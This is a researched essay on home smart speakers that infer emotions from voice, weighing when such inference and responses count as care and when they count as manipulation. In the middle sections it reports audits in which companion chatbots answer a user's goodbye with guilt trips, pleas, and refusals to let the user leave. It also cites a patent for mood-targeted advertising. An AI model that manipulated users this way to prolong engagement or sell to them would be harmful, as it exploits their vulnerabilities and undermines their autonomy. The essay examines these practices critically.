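The same point matters for emergencies. If Ruth had fallen and was not answering, a call for help could save her life, while a mistaken call would waste someone's evening. If the benefit of a needed call were 99 times the harm of a mistaken one, the threshold would be 1%. But that threshold applies to the probability that Ruth needs help, and a sad voice is very weak evidence of a fall. Calling for help because she sounds sad would usually achieve little, which is why the table gives it such a high threshold.

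The downsides of acting and of not acting also change with the moment. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry. *Under Pressure* (2025), on stress at work, warns that a prompt that competes with an urgent demand may be less effective or even worsen the stress. Mia is halfway through an equation, so a question about her feelings would disrupt her more now than when she has finished.

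The formula treats each decision separately, but mistakes add up. Mia might not mind one misplaced question, but by the fifth she might stop asking the speaker for homework help. A developer could raise C after every unwanted response, or cap the number of daily responses. LookOut's users could set the benefits and costs themselves, or set the two thresholds directly.

### Six responses, from least to most intrusive

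The speaker could choose not to act on Mia's mood, or it could adjust its tone or pace, ask an open question, change something in the room, suggest a person or an activity, or urge her to get outside help.

Doing nothing means the speaker explains the algebra as it would have anyway. If Mia is miserable, she misses any comfort a response might have given her. If she wants to be left alone, this is the only option that has no downside for her. It is also easy to mistake for a fault, because an assistant that has decided to stay quiet looks the same as one that has noticed nothing. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) addressed this in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* with a prototype for people exploring data on a computer. It kept a record that showed users some of the times it had held back and why.

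Developers can also discourage an assistant from staying silent about emotions by the way they score its replies. For a neutral speaker, the emotionally adaptive assistant in *Sympatheia* (2026) should answer the question without commenting on the person's emotional state. But in the listening test, raters could give a high score only to a reply that specifically acknowledged how the user felt. The raters also saw the user's emotion written down before they heard the replies. Such a test can measure how well an assistant responds to a known feeling, but it provides little evidence about how often the assistant should respond to an uncertain one.

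A change of tone or pace takes little effort, and the speaker can reverse it in the next sentence. The main risk is condescension. If Mia is only bored, a slow, gentle explanation may imply that she can't follow. Cheerfulness can also be unwelcome. Several participants in *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025) found their robot's positivity excessive at times. Hidden influence is a separate problem, because Mia can't object to a change she doesn't notice.

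An open question interrupts Mia and requires an answer. "Do you want another example, or is that enough for tonight?" puts little pressure on her, because it makes sense whether she is sad, tired or bored. "You sound sad. Do you want to talk about it?" puts more pressure on her, because Dana and Leo would also hear the guess, and if she wants to be left alone, she has to say so in front of them. LookOut reduced this pressure by making its questions easy to refuse. Users could answer "not now" or "go away", and if they ignored a question, LookOut disappeared after a while.

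Dimming the lights or putting on music affects everyone in the room. The sudden change might frighten Leo, and Dana might need the light. It also reveals the AI's guess to everyone. Once the family learns that the lights dim when someone sounds upset, they will look round to see who it is, and a girl who hoped nobody would notice her mood will have everyone's attention.

The speaker needs some idea of what is wrong before it suggests a person or an activity. Otherwise, it might tell Mia to talk to Tom when she is upset about an argument with him. Suggestions can also be impractical. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot recommended a matcha to someone at five in the morning. Someone who wants to be left alone has to turn the advice down, and someone who is already upset may hear it as criticism.

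Urging Mia to call a helpline or see a doctor is the most intrusive of the six responses. If the reading is wrong, this advice could frighten her or make her think an ordinary bad evening is an illness. After repeated false alarms, the family could also start to ignore real ones. A flat voice during homework would not justify urging her to get help, but Mia saying she wanted to hurt herself would, however calm she sounded.

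### Whether responding helps

There is little direct evidence from homes. *Emotion-Aware Smart Home Automation Based on the eBICA Model* (Yamauchi, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. Forty young adults sorted receipts in a classroom furnished as a home while a robot vacuum cleaner moved around. The vacuum then knocked over a shelf, and scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire rose by 7 to 10 points on average. Next, 15 people watched a video about a new collision-avoidance system, and the vacuum stopped bumping into the furniture. Their anxiety scores fell by 6.3 points. A control group of 10 watched an advertisement while the vacuum behaved as before, and their scores fell by 3.3 points.

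Yamauchi and colleagues tested each group's change separately and found a significant fall in anxiety in the first group but not in the control group, which doesn't establish a difference between the two. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a difference of 3.0 points with a standard error of 3.5, which could easily be due to chance. Another 15 people went through a longer version with the same avoidance system, and their anxiety fell by 3.7 points, barely more than in the control group.

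The experiment also involved no emotion inference. The researchers knew that the shelf had fallen, chose the response in advance and steered the vacuum by hand. The vacuum no longer hit things, which would be an improvement whatever the participants felt. In the full design, software would estimate the person's emotion and choose the action it predicted would bring them closest to a target feeling, such as calm. The formula for that choice has no term for the harm of acting on a wrong estimate.

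Just-in-time interventions are prompts that a phone delivers when the user seems to need them. Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, tested whether the timing makes a difference. Participants wore a heart sensor for several days. Software prompted them to do a one-minute exercise either at random times or when their heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats) had been unusually low for their level of movement in 13 of the past 28 minutes. The first trial, with 60 people, used slow breathing. The second, with 50, used either attention to the breath or attention to a nearby object.

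Stress and rumination (going over the same negative thoughts) fell slightly after the exercises in both trials, by about a tenth of a point on five-point scales, with no detectable difference between timed and random prompts. The timed prompts did produce a larger rise in heart rate variability, so the sensor was picking up something real.

The null result is weaker in the first trial because only 20 of the 60 participants received any timed prompts, compared with 44 of 50 in the second. Every prompt in both trials led to an exercise, so part of the fall in stress may have come from rating it twice within a few minutes.

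Some trials ask people how they feel instead of using a sensor. In *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025) had eight adults rate their stress from 0 to 100 three times a day. The app recommended nothing for ratings below 40. As ratings rose above that, it recommended breathing exercises, then mindfulness, then muscle relaxation. Average stress fell from 48.0 before an exercise to 42.1 just after it. This is a promising sign at most, because the trial had only eight participants and no control group. In a 2026 pilot with 27 students, *Feasibility and preliminary effects of an individually customizable ecological momentary stress management*, participants also reported less stress after using an exercise in response to a stressful event they had told the app about.

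In a longer study by Quan and colleagues, 19 adults spent two weeks describing events in their day to a chatbot called PAIR, which estimated their emotions from the words and then guided them through a short conversation. Across 1,093 sessions, their own ratings of how pleasant they felt rose by an average of 0.5 points within a session, on a nine-point scale. The ratings rose by 1.9 points in sessions that began in an anxious state and fell by 0.1 in sessions that began in a good mood. Part of that pattern would appear without any chatbot, because people who start at a low point tend to drift back towards their usual mood. The study had no control group to show how large that part was.

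PAIR chose among four kinds of advice: changing the situation, shifting attention, rethinking the event, and calming the body or otherwise managing the reaction. Quan and colleagues detected no difference among them in how much people's mood improved. PAIR used emotional intensity to decide which advice to give, but it was poor at estimating arousal. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with people's own ratings, partly because it converted speech to text and lost the tone.

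Research on robots raises a similar doubt about whether the benefit comes from adapting to emotion. The 15-minute robot conversations mentioned above improved people's short-term well-being, but novelty may explain the effect. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) describes a long-term experiment with a robot that could adapt very little. People still told it more about themselves over time and reported better moods, much as they did in similar experiments with a robot that used a language model. Because these experiments were separate, they can't rule out a benefit from adaptation, but company and a chance to talk may account for much of the improvement.

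*Personalized interventions for behaviour change* reviewed 62 just-in-time systems for habits such as exercise, diet and drinking. For 71% of them, researchers aimed to test whether the system was feasible, acceptable or usable. Only 13 relied entirely on passive sensing, as a kitchen speaker would. For now, developers have some reason to offer short exercises to people who want them, but hardly any reason to think that inferring a person's mood is a good way to decide when to offer them.

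### Why asking often works better than inferring

The best comparison between asking people whether support would help and detecting their distress comes from Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*. They recruited 25 adults in Switzerland who had depressive symptoms and were looking for a therapist. A phone app surveyed them six times a day. Each time, it randomly applied one of four rules for deciding whether to send a prompt encouraging them to contact someone for support. Under the first rule, the app sent a prompt when the person rated their negative feelings, stress, loneliness or rumination at 5 or more out of 7. Under the second, it sent one when a rating was unusually high for that person. Under the third, it asked whether talking to someone about what was troubling them would help at that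 moment, and sent a prompt only if they said yes. Under the fourth, it never sent one.

People sought support after 43% of the prompts that followed a yes, compared with 22% to 23% of those triggered by distress ratings. They also rated the timing of the prompts that followed a yes as better. Both differences remained after Elmer and colleagues accounted for differences between participants. Helpfulness ratings also favoured asking, but that difference did not remain after the same adjustment.

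The participants rated their own distress, so the ratings were far more reliable than any label inferred from a voice. Even so, most of the prompts that the ratings triggered led to nothing. Even a perfect emotion classifier would establish only that someone is distressed, not that they want to talk or that anyone is free to talk to them.

Asking produces fewer prompts, which is a drawback. The app sent 46 after a yes and 221 under the fixed cutoff. If the rates above held for every prompt, people sought support about 20 times after saying yes and about 50 times under the cutoff. Some people who would have said no may have been glad of a prompt. But the cutoff also produced about 170 prompts that people didn't act on, and in a kitchen other people would hear them. The app limited the nuisance by stopping after two prompts in a day.

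Prompts led people to seek more support than they did at similar moments when the app sent none, but their negative feelings, stress, loneliness and rumination did not fall significantly more. Two of the 25 participants reported fairly strong negative effects. The trial was too small to settle whether such prompts work, but it is better evidence about when people accept them.

A conversation can also make up for a poor guess. Users of PAIR rated how well it understood them at 5.45 out of 7 on average, and the rating was almost unrelated to the accuracy of its numerical estimates, which they never saw. In interviews, 14 of the 19 said follow-up questions had helped it reach the right interpretation.

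The mistakes people noticed did seem to matter. Participants wrote corrections in 4% of sessions. Their mood worsened by an average of 0.27 points in those sessions and improved by 0.56 in the others, though it started at similar levels. A bad conversation could have caused both the correction and the worse mood, so this doesn't prove that the misunderstanding did the harm. Of the 37 corrections of chatbot mistakes, 15 were about the emotion itself, and the rest were about the situation, what the chatbot remembered, or the kind of support the person wanted. One participant explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Another sometimes wanted only to be heard and found solutions overwhelming. A question such as "Do you want ideas, or do you just want to tell me about it?" would have helped in both cases.

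Even a human observer often misjudges when to offer help. Before building their prototype, Khan and colleagues had a researcher play an AI assistant for 14 people exploring a public data dashboard. The researcher could see each person's screen and hear them thinking aloud, and made 70 unprompted offers of help, of which people accepted 38. Many of the other offers came at a bad time or were unwelcome, and some would have worked better as a question. When 16 other people later tried the prototype, some left all its sensing switched on but limited it to asking or staying silent. A kitchen speaker could likewise have separate settings for what it analyses and what it may do as a result.

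People can also tire of questions, especially vague ones. The 20 people who tried the assistant in *ProAgent* (2025) preferred concrete help, such as arrival times and discounts, to generic questions and broad suggestions. Answering "How are you feeling?" is more work for Mia and doesn't help her. The offer of another example is concrete, and she can accept or refuse it in a word.

### When asking fails

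Leo, who is five, can answer some questions, but while he is crying he may not answer, or he may agree with whatever the speaker suggests. The speaker could try to detect crying instead of asking him, but this is harder in a home than in a laboratory. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports that, on a score combining precision and recall, models trained on laboratory recordings of crying babies fell from 65.6% to 23.6% when tested on recordings from real homes. A model trained on home recordings reached 61.3%.

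Even a perfect cry detector could not distinguish crying over a bumped knee from crying over a missing parent, but Dana can because she is kneeling next to Leo. While an adult is looking after him, the speaker has nothing useful to add, and a cheerful offer of a song might get in her way. If he were crying alone, the speaker should alert an adult, though whom to alert is a separate question.

If Ruth developed dementia, she might not remember what had upset her, or might lose track of the question and say she was fine. Asking again could distress her. It would be better to ask her earlier, while she could still decide, which responses she would want and which she would hate. She might choose a piece of music, or ask that the speaker never comment on her mood. Her carers would need to review those choices as she changed, and judge from her behaviour whether the music still helped.

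People can't always answer honestly when others are present. Mia may say "I'm fine" because Dana is listening, and someone who is afraid of another person in the room may have no safe way to say anything else. The speaker should still accept the answer and drop the subject, because pressing Mia would make her defend it in front of the person she didn't want to tell.

The speaker shouldn't ask someone it has merely overheard how they are feeling. Suppose Dana, who hasn't spoken to the speaker, sounds strained while she comforts Leo. If it asked whether she was all right, she would learn that it had been analyzing her voice while she worked. The children would hear the question too, and Mia might repeat it to Ana at dinner.

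## When acting on inferred distress is care and when it is manipulation

A gentle voice could help Mia through her algebra, but it could also keep her talking to a device whose maker profits from the conversation. Inferring her mood more accurately would not settle which is happening, because an accurate reading is as useful for exploiting her as for comforting her. The answer depends on how the device influences her and whose interests that influence serves, and philosophers disagree about which of these makes it manipulation.

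### What makes an influence manipulative

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, tricking them or pressuring them.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Susser and his colleagues think the deepest harm is to autonomy, since a person can lose control of a decision even if they lose nothing else. The definition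 closely fits the misuse of emotion inference, because a sad person may be easier to sway and may not know that the system has inferred her sadness.

The definition doesn't easily cover guilt trips and nagging, because people usually notice them. Its defenders can reply that someone who notices the pressure and gives in has either made their own choice, though for a bad reason, or been unable to resist, in which case the pressure was coercion. But guilt trips are such a standard example of manipulation that many philosophers would rather change the definition than exclude them.

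Noggle (1996) observes in *Manipulative Actions* that manipulation is common between friends and loved ones. He argues that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation, and that manipulating someone means trying to move them away from any of these ideals. A guilt trip is therefore manipulative even when it is obvious, because it aims to produce more guilt than the situation warrants. Noggle's standard is the influencer's own view of what the other person should believe or feel, while other supporters of this approach use an objective standard. The objective standard is easier to apply to a chatbot, since it is unclear whether a chatbot has any view about how guilty Mia should feel.

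Some manipulation involves no deception. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This pressure falls short of coercion, but it has replaced the medical reasons for taking the drug.

### When nobody intended it

These accounts are mainly about human manipulators, who want something. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

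An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. It may never act on that incentive, for example because it wasn't trained long enough to discover how. Carroll and colleagues therefore say a system has "intent" when its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning towards an objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible.

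Intent in this sense is hard to establish. Formal tests depend on what the system expects its action to cause and how much it values the result, but a language model has no readable list of its expectations or goals. Observing how it adapts may help. If Mia stopped responding to a gentle voice, and the speaker switched to jokes and then to flattery, each time keeping her in the conversation, that would look more like planning than accident.

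But if the definition leaves out intent, a single harmful message that a system produced while trying replies at random could count as manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a way to avoid this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks manipulators are careless about whether their influence shows people any reason to do what the manipulators want. An engineer who tests twenty replies and keeps the one that produces the longest conversations may not intend to manipulate anyone, but on Klenk's account the engineer is at fault for never asking why that reply worked. This standard is more practical for a home product because a company's records can show whether anyone asked.

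Harm is no easier to measure, because it requires estimating how Mia's mood would have changed over the evening without the system. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad for her. Ana might consider less time on homework harmful, while Mia might find it a relief.

### What care requires

A smart speaker could avoid manipulation by ignoring everyone's distress, but that would hardly be caring. Care ethics, a tradition associated with Nel Noddings and Joan Tronto, starts from relationships in which people depend on one another. For Tronto, good care means noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently and paying attention to how the person responds to the help. Developers can be judged by these standards whether or not their machines can care about anyone.

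Emotion inference can at most help the speaker notice that Mia is distressed. To help her competently, the speaker has to know what is wrong, which it can't learn from a "sad" label. It also has to pay attention to how she receives help and stop when she shows that she doesn't want it, even if it inferred her emotion correctly.

The philosopher Marcia Baron's view of manipulation also leaves room for this positive duty. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a tendency to influence others too much or in the wrong way. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when one should, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home, so doing nothing is not always respectful.

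Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good without their agreement. It is easiest to defend for Leo, who is too young to make many decisions, and for people whose dementia prevents them from understanding a choice. It can also seem reasonable for an adult who is about to abandon her own decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away, which arguably supports her choice.

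The philosopher Massimo Renzo objects that the friend, who may want her to be happy, is still imposing an end on her and not treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her goals. On a middle view, the manipulation is justified on balance, but helping openly would have been better. This matters for a speaker because it can usually help openly. If Mia asked on Sunday to stop work at nine each night, it can remind her on Tuesday without making the algebra seem duller than it is.

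The case for paternalism also depends on the helper understanding the situation. The friend knows about the abusive partner, but the smart speaker may have only a label that would be right 7% of the time under the previous section's assumptions.

A speaker has to use some tone of voice, but that doesn't justify choosing whichever tone sells the most. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, sometimes argue that influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

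### Five questions and five cases

A developer can't wait for philosophers to agree on a definition. Five questions capture most of what the accounts above treat as important:

- Whose goal does the response serve?
- Could the company explain it openly to the person without spoiling its effect?
- Does it give the person a reason, or use a weakness?
- Would they endorse it later if they knew how it worked?
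- Can they refuse it without paying a price?

A person's later approval of an influence can be unreliable, because the influence may have changed how they judge it. Someone who has come to depend on a nightly chat may approve of the pleas that kept them there. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. The earlier answer is a useful check because people give it before the influence can change them.

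The table applies the questions to five responses. The answers are judgements about typical versions of each case, and details could change them.

| Response | Whose goal | Open to explanation | Reason or weakness | Later endorsement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gentler voice | Mia's, if it helps her learn | Yes | Neither | Likely | Hard if she doesn't notice |
| Lights dimmed without a word | The sad person's, perhaps not the others' | Yes, but awkward in company | Neither | Depends on the person | Possible only afterwards |
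| An ice-cream offer to a sad person | Mostly the seller's | Perhaps not | Often a weakness | Doubtful | Easy, if the offer isn't repeated |
| A plea not to end the chat | The company's | Not honestly | A weakness | Unlikely | Possible, but unpleasant |
| A suggestion to ring a friend | The person's | Yes | A reason | Likely | Easy |

Mia may not notice the gentler voice, so it is hidden in one sense. But if it only makes the explanation easier to follow, it doesn't exploit a weakness in her decision-making, so it doesn't meet Susser and colleagues' full definition of manipulation. Using the same voice to wear down her resistance to a paid tutoring plan would meet that definition. Shlomo Cohen's broader account, also in the encyclopedia, might count even the harmless use as manipulation. He includes many of the small ways people put one another at ease, and concludes that manipulation isn't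 typically bad. Cohen and Susser might therefore disagree about whether to call the gentler voice manipulation while both allowing the speaker to use it.

Definitions of manipulation may differ on whether dimming the lights manipulates Ruth, who can see that the lights have changed but not why. If the change alters only her mood, a definition concerned with decisions may not apply. Noggle's definition does apply, because it covers emotions. If Ruth is grieving for a friend, trying to soothe her could move her away from sadness she has good reason to feel. Anne Barnhill offers a similar definition but adds that manipulation typically works against a person's self-interest. By that standard, soothing Ruth might not be manipulation. One way to avoid the dispute would be to ask her whether she would like the lights lower.

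Whether the ice cream offer is manipulative depends mostly on whether the assistant is open about its reason. If Ruth sounds sad and the assistant says "Ice cream is on offer today", it hides why it is suggesting ice cream, whereas "You sound sad, and I can order ice cream" tells her. Giving the reason largely removes Susser and colleagues' objection, but Noggle's might remain if the offer makes Ruth want ice cream more than she has reason to. The seller's motive also stays the same. If Tom gives Leo ice cream after a bumped knee, he may also be exploiting a weakness for sugar, but he has nothing to sell and will notice if Leo would prefer a hug.

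The accounts disagree most about the chatbot's plea. The person knows that the chatbot is asking them to stay, so the influence is not hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give guilt trips as a reason not to tie manipulation too closely to covertness, even though covertness is often a good warning sign. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, and say that someone who knows about an influence but doesn't assent to it has been coerced. "Coerced" seems too strong a word for the effect of a sad message on a phone. Noggle's account explains the wrong better, because guilt would be fitting only if leaving hurt the chatbot, and the chatbot's message is poor evidence that it does. On the accounts based on pressure, the plea can be manipulative even if the guilt is fitting.

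All of these accounts would allow the speaker to suggest ringing a friend, if it does so only once and accepts a no. Repeating the suggestion every night would be nagging.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Real products make this plea. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to tell an app they are leaving.

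The researchers then tested six apps, with 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's companion. The researchers followed with a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
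| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline rate of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it would lower the rate to 31.2%. No human user was trying to leave, although the abstract describes the messages as "real farewells". But the apps' replies were real and came after only four exchanges, so the tactics did not depend on a long relationship. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, promised something interesting, demanded an answer or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

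To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then had to choose and send one of three goodbyes. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra messages, average | Extra time, average |
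|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complaint that it was too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plea of emotional need | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five lines kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The paper reports that they increased engagement by up to 14 times, although its average message counts give a ratio of nearly 16. Time increased about sixfold, a difference of at most 82 seconds. Both ratios are large partly because hardly anyone replied to the polite goodbye.

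The line that kept people in the chat most effectively was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Many people stayed to ask what it was, but a human friend could say the same thing innocently. The line becomes manipulative if there is nothing worth saying, or if the company uses it because it delays people. Participants who received it reported more curiosity than those who got a polite goodbye, but in a later experiment with 1,160 people, those who received it did not report more enjoyment. The line's effect was about the same after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

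De Freitas and colleagues found no evidence that guilt explained the extra engagement for any of the lines, including the plea of emotional need. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75.4% of the participants restated their wish to leave and 42.8% replied politely. One person reassured Jessie that "You have been more than enough." So an attempt to make someone feel guilty may keep them talking out of politeness instead. But Jessie was a stranger to the participants, so the experiment can't establish how much guilt Leo might feel about switching off a robot he had talked to every day for a year.

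These tactics don't reliably drive customers away. In a final experiment, 1,137 adults each read one reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea of need and 74 after the refusal to let the user go. After the hint of something more to say, which had kept people longest, it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they apparently did not mind enough to leave.

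The apps did not need to infer distress to do any of this, because the user's goodbye was the trigger. The study also concerned apps that sell companionship, which De Freitas and colleagues distinguish from practical assistants such as Alexa. It is still relevant to Ana's kitchen because a system that also inferred loneliness could make its pleas only when they were most likely to work.

### Selling to someone who sounds unwell or sad

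According to Techzine's *Amazon patents Alexa technology that analyzes voice for disease or depression*, Amazon applied for a patent in March 2017, and later received it, on a voice assistant that could detect a user's illness or emotional state and suggest purchases in response. *Amazon Files for Patent to Detect User Illness and Emotional State* describes an example in which a user coughs while telling Alexa that she is hungry. Alexa suggests a recipe for chicken soup. When she declines, it offers to order cough drops for delivery within an hour.

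MacSurfer's *Alexa Wants to Know How You're Feeling Today* reports that the patent also lists sadness, fear, boredom and stress among the states Alexa might recognise, and "audio advertisements or promotions" among the possible responses. The first claim, reproduced in RPX's *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users*, describes a speaker that determines that several users are present, tags the audience accordingly, and then detects a sore throat rather than an emotion.

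These documents show that Amazon thought the idea of choosing an advertisement because someone sounded sad was worth protecting, but they don't establish that Alexa has ever done it. A patent gives a company the right to stop others from using an invention, and companies patent many things they never sell.

The cough drops also show that selling can be helpful. A person with a cough may want them, and she can hear why Alexa is offering. Offering a product to someone because she is sad is harder to defend, since it may do nothing about the cause, whereas cough drops are meant for coughs. The seller would also gain from learning what people buy when they feel worst, even if they regret it the next day.

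### Why a speaker isn't just being tactful

People adjust to one another's moods all the time, and nobody thinks they should announce it first. Tom lowers his voice when Mia looks miserable, and Dana waits until Leo is calm before asking him to tidy up. If this is kindness when a person does it, it seems odd to call it manipulation when a smart speaker does the same. Retailers use a similar argument. *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023), a review of 43 articles, cites a defence that compares shops that adapt to customers' emotions to a small town "where everybody knows your name".

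The comparison is partly right. Requiring a spoken warning before every change of tone would be absurd, and a speaker that stayed cheerful during a family crisis would be worse than one that adapted. But familiarity alone can't justify an influence, since families also sulk and guilt-trip, as Noggle points out.

One difference between manipulation by a relative and manipulation by a company is scale. If Tom has a manipulative habit, his family can learn to recognise it and complain. A company can test many responses to sadness on a very large number of people, keep whichever increases purchases, and use it in every home at once. Mia would face a tactic that had already worked on thousands of others, and she would have no comparable knowledge of the company.

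Tom will probably forget how Mia sounded on a Tuesday in March, but a system that keeps its inferences could learn that she gives in more easily late at night or after an argument. Even if this record of her weak moments were accurate and kept with good intentions, it would be dangerous if the company later changed how it used the record.

Commercial interest matters most. Tom usually wants Mia to feel better, and gains nothing if she stays sad. A company that earns money from advertising or from the time people spend using its product may gain from comforting her, but it may also gain if she keeps needing comfort. Katirai reports a concern that emotion recognition will move from recognising behaviour to predicting it and eventually controlling it. The small-town shopkeeper also has something to sell, but customers can see the shopkeeper's face and hear from neighbours about the prices.

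These replies don't show that it is wrong for a speaker to use a gentle voice without announcing it. They have little force against a speaker that changes its tone for one answer, keeps no record and isn't used to sell anything. For such a device, a general explanation at setup and an off switch would probably be enough. Storing a person's moods, or using them to sell something or prolong a conversation, requires that person's separate agreement.

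### Older people who depend on the system

People have less freedom in that choice if they need the device to keep living at home. *Healthy and Happy* (Hartmann, Rubeis and Primc, 2024) examined emotion recognition in assisted-living systems, which monitor daily activities so that older or disabled people need less help. Of the 15 technical papers that met its criteria, seven described a response to the detected emotion. One system adjusted the lights based on sensors hidden in a couch. A robot suggested reading, music or a glass of water. Another robot encouraged people to go out or meet others, and told caregivers about low moods or "strange behaviour", such as staying in bed too long.

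Most of these designs aimed to replace negative emotions with positive ones. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this aim is based on a misunderstanding of what sadness and anger are for. People grieve because they have lost someone who mattered, and may be angry because they can no longer live as they used to. Accepting such feelings can be healthier than suppressing them. If Ruth is upset that she can no longer climb the stairs, a stairlift or a visit might help with the cause, while softer lighting would treat her reaction as the problem.

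Hartmann and colleagues also warn that reports to caregivers could pressure people to hide what they feel. Ruth might stop crying in the living room if she knew it would prompt a worried call from Ana. The system would then record fewer sad moments, and its makers could wrongly conclude that she felt better. The warning is an argument about likely effects, because the researchers reviewed designs and did not study residents living with them.

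They regard mild responses, such as changes of light or music, as fairly harmless and probably not very effective, but they still see cause for concern. If the benefit is so small, it is harder to justify monitoring someone's emotions all day to provide it. And once the sensors are in place, the owner can replace the mild response with a more intrusive one, such as a message to a relative.

Still, some older people may want the help. A widower might be glad of a robot that suggests a walk when he has been silent all day, especially if he chose that himself. Hartmann and colleagues leave open whether people with dementia could benefit and call for research with the people concerned. The most revealing question is whether the person can refuse. Ruth has a real choice if she can turn off the emotion features and keep the fall detector, but if they come as a package, refusing could leave her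 unable to live at home.

### What the EU's ban covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, in some circumstances. The ban applies only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to.

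A separate part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban is more relevant to Leo, and perhaps to Ruth, because it doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique. It still applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

The threshold of harm excludes many cases. A tub of ice cream that Ruth buys because she is sad would not meet it, though repeated sales that put her in debt might. A plea that keeps Mia in a chat for another 42 seconds is trivial, but months of lost sleep may not be. According to the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, harms can accumulate over time. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that when platforms keep people online after they want to leave, an undone load of laundry hardly matters, but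 years of scrolling do. Even if Mia lost months of sleep, someone would have to show that the system's technique changed her decisions and that she would otherwise have gone to bed.

The word "purposefully" raises the question of intent again. Writing about the draft Act, Franklin and colleagues connect the word to whether a system can be understood as planning its influence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that a system's intention can come from its designer, but concedes that this becomes complicated when the system acts autonomously. A company whose model had picked up a pleading style in training could argue that nobody had used the technique on purpose. The final law weakens that defence, because an effect on behaviour can be enough even if nobody aimed for it, and under the recitals the company need not have intended the harm.

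China specifically bans emotional manipulation, whereas the EU's ban in Article 5 depends on distorted behaviour and its consequences. Article 5 would therefore probably not cover lights that change Ruth's mood but none of her decisions, even if she would have hated to learn why they dimmed.

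## Children, guests and domestic workers who never agreed to be read

When Ana set up the kitchen speaker, she accepted the maker's terms for a room that six people use. Tom, Ruth and Dana never saw those terms, Mia may have watched her mother tap "agree", and Leo can't read. A friend who comes to dinner may not know the speaker is there. Even if the speaker never tried to influence any of them, its maker would need to justify inferring what they feel and keeping the results.

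### Why Ana's consent isn't enough

Consent justifies something only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, can refuse without losing much, and can change their mind later. Ana more or less meets these conditions. Dana depends on the family for wages and Ruth depends on it for care, so neither can refuse as easily. Leo wouldn't understand what he was being asked.

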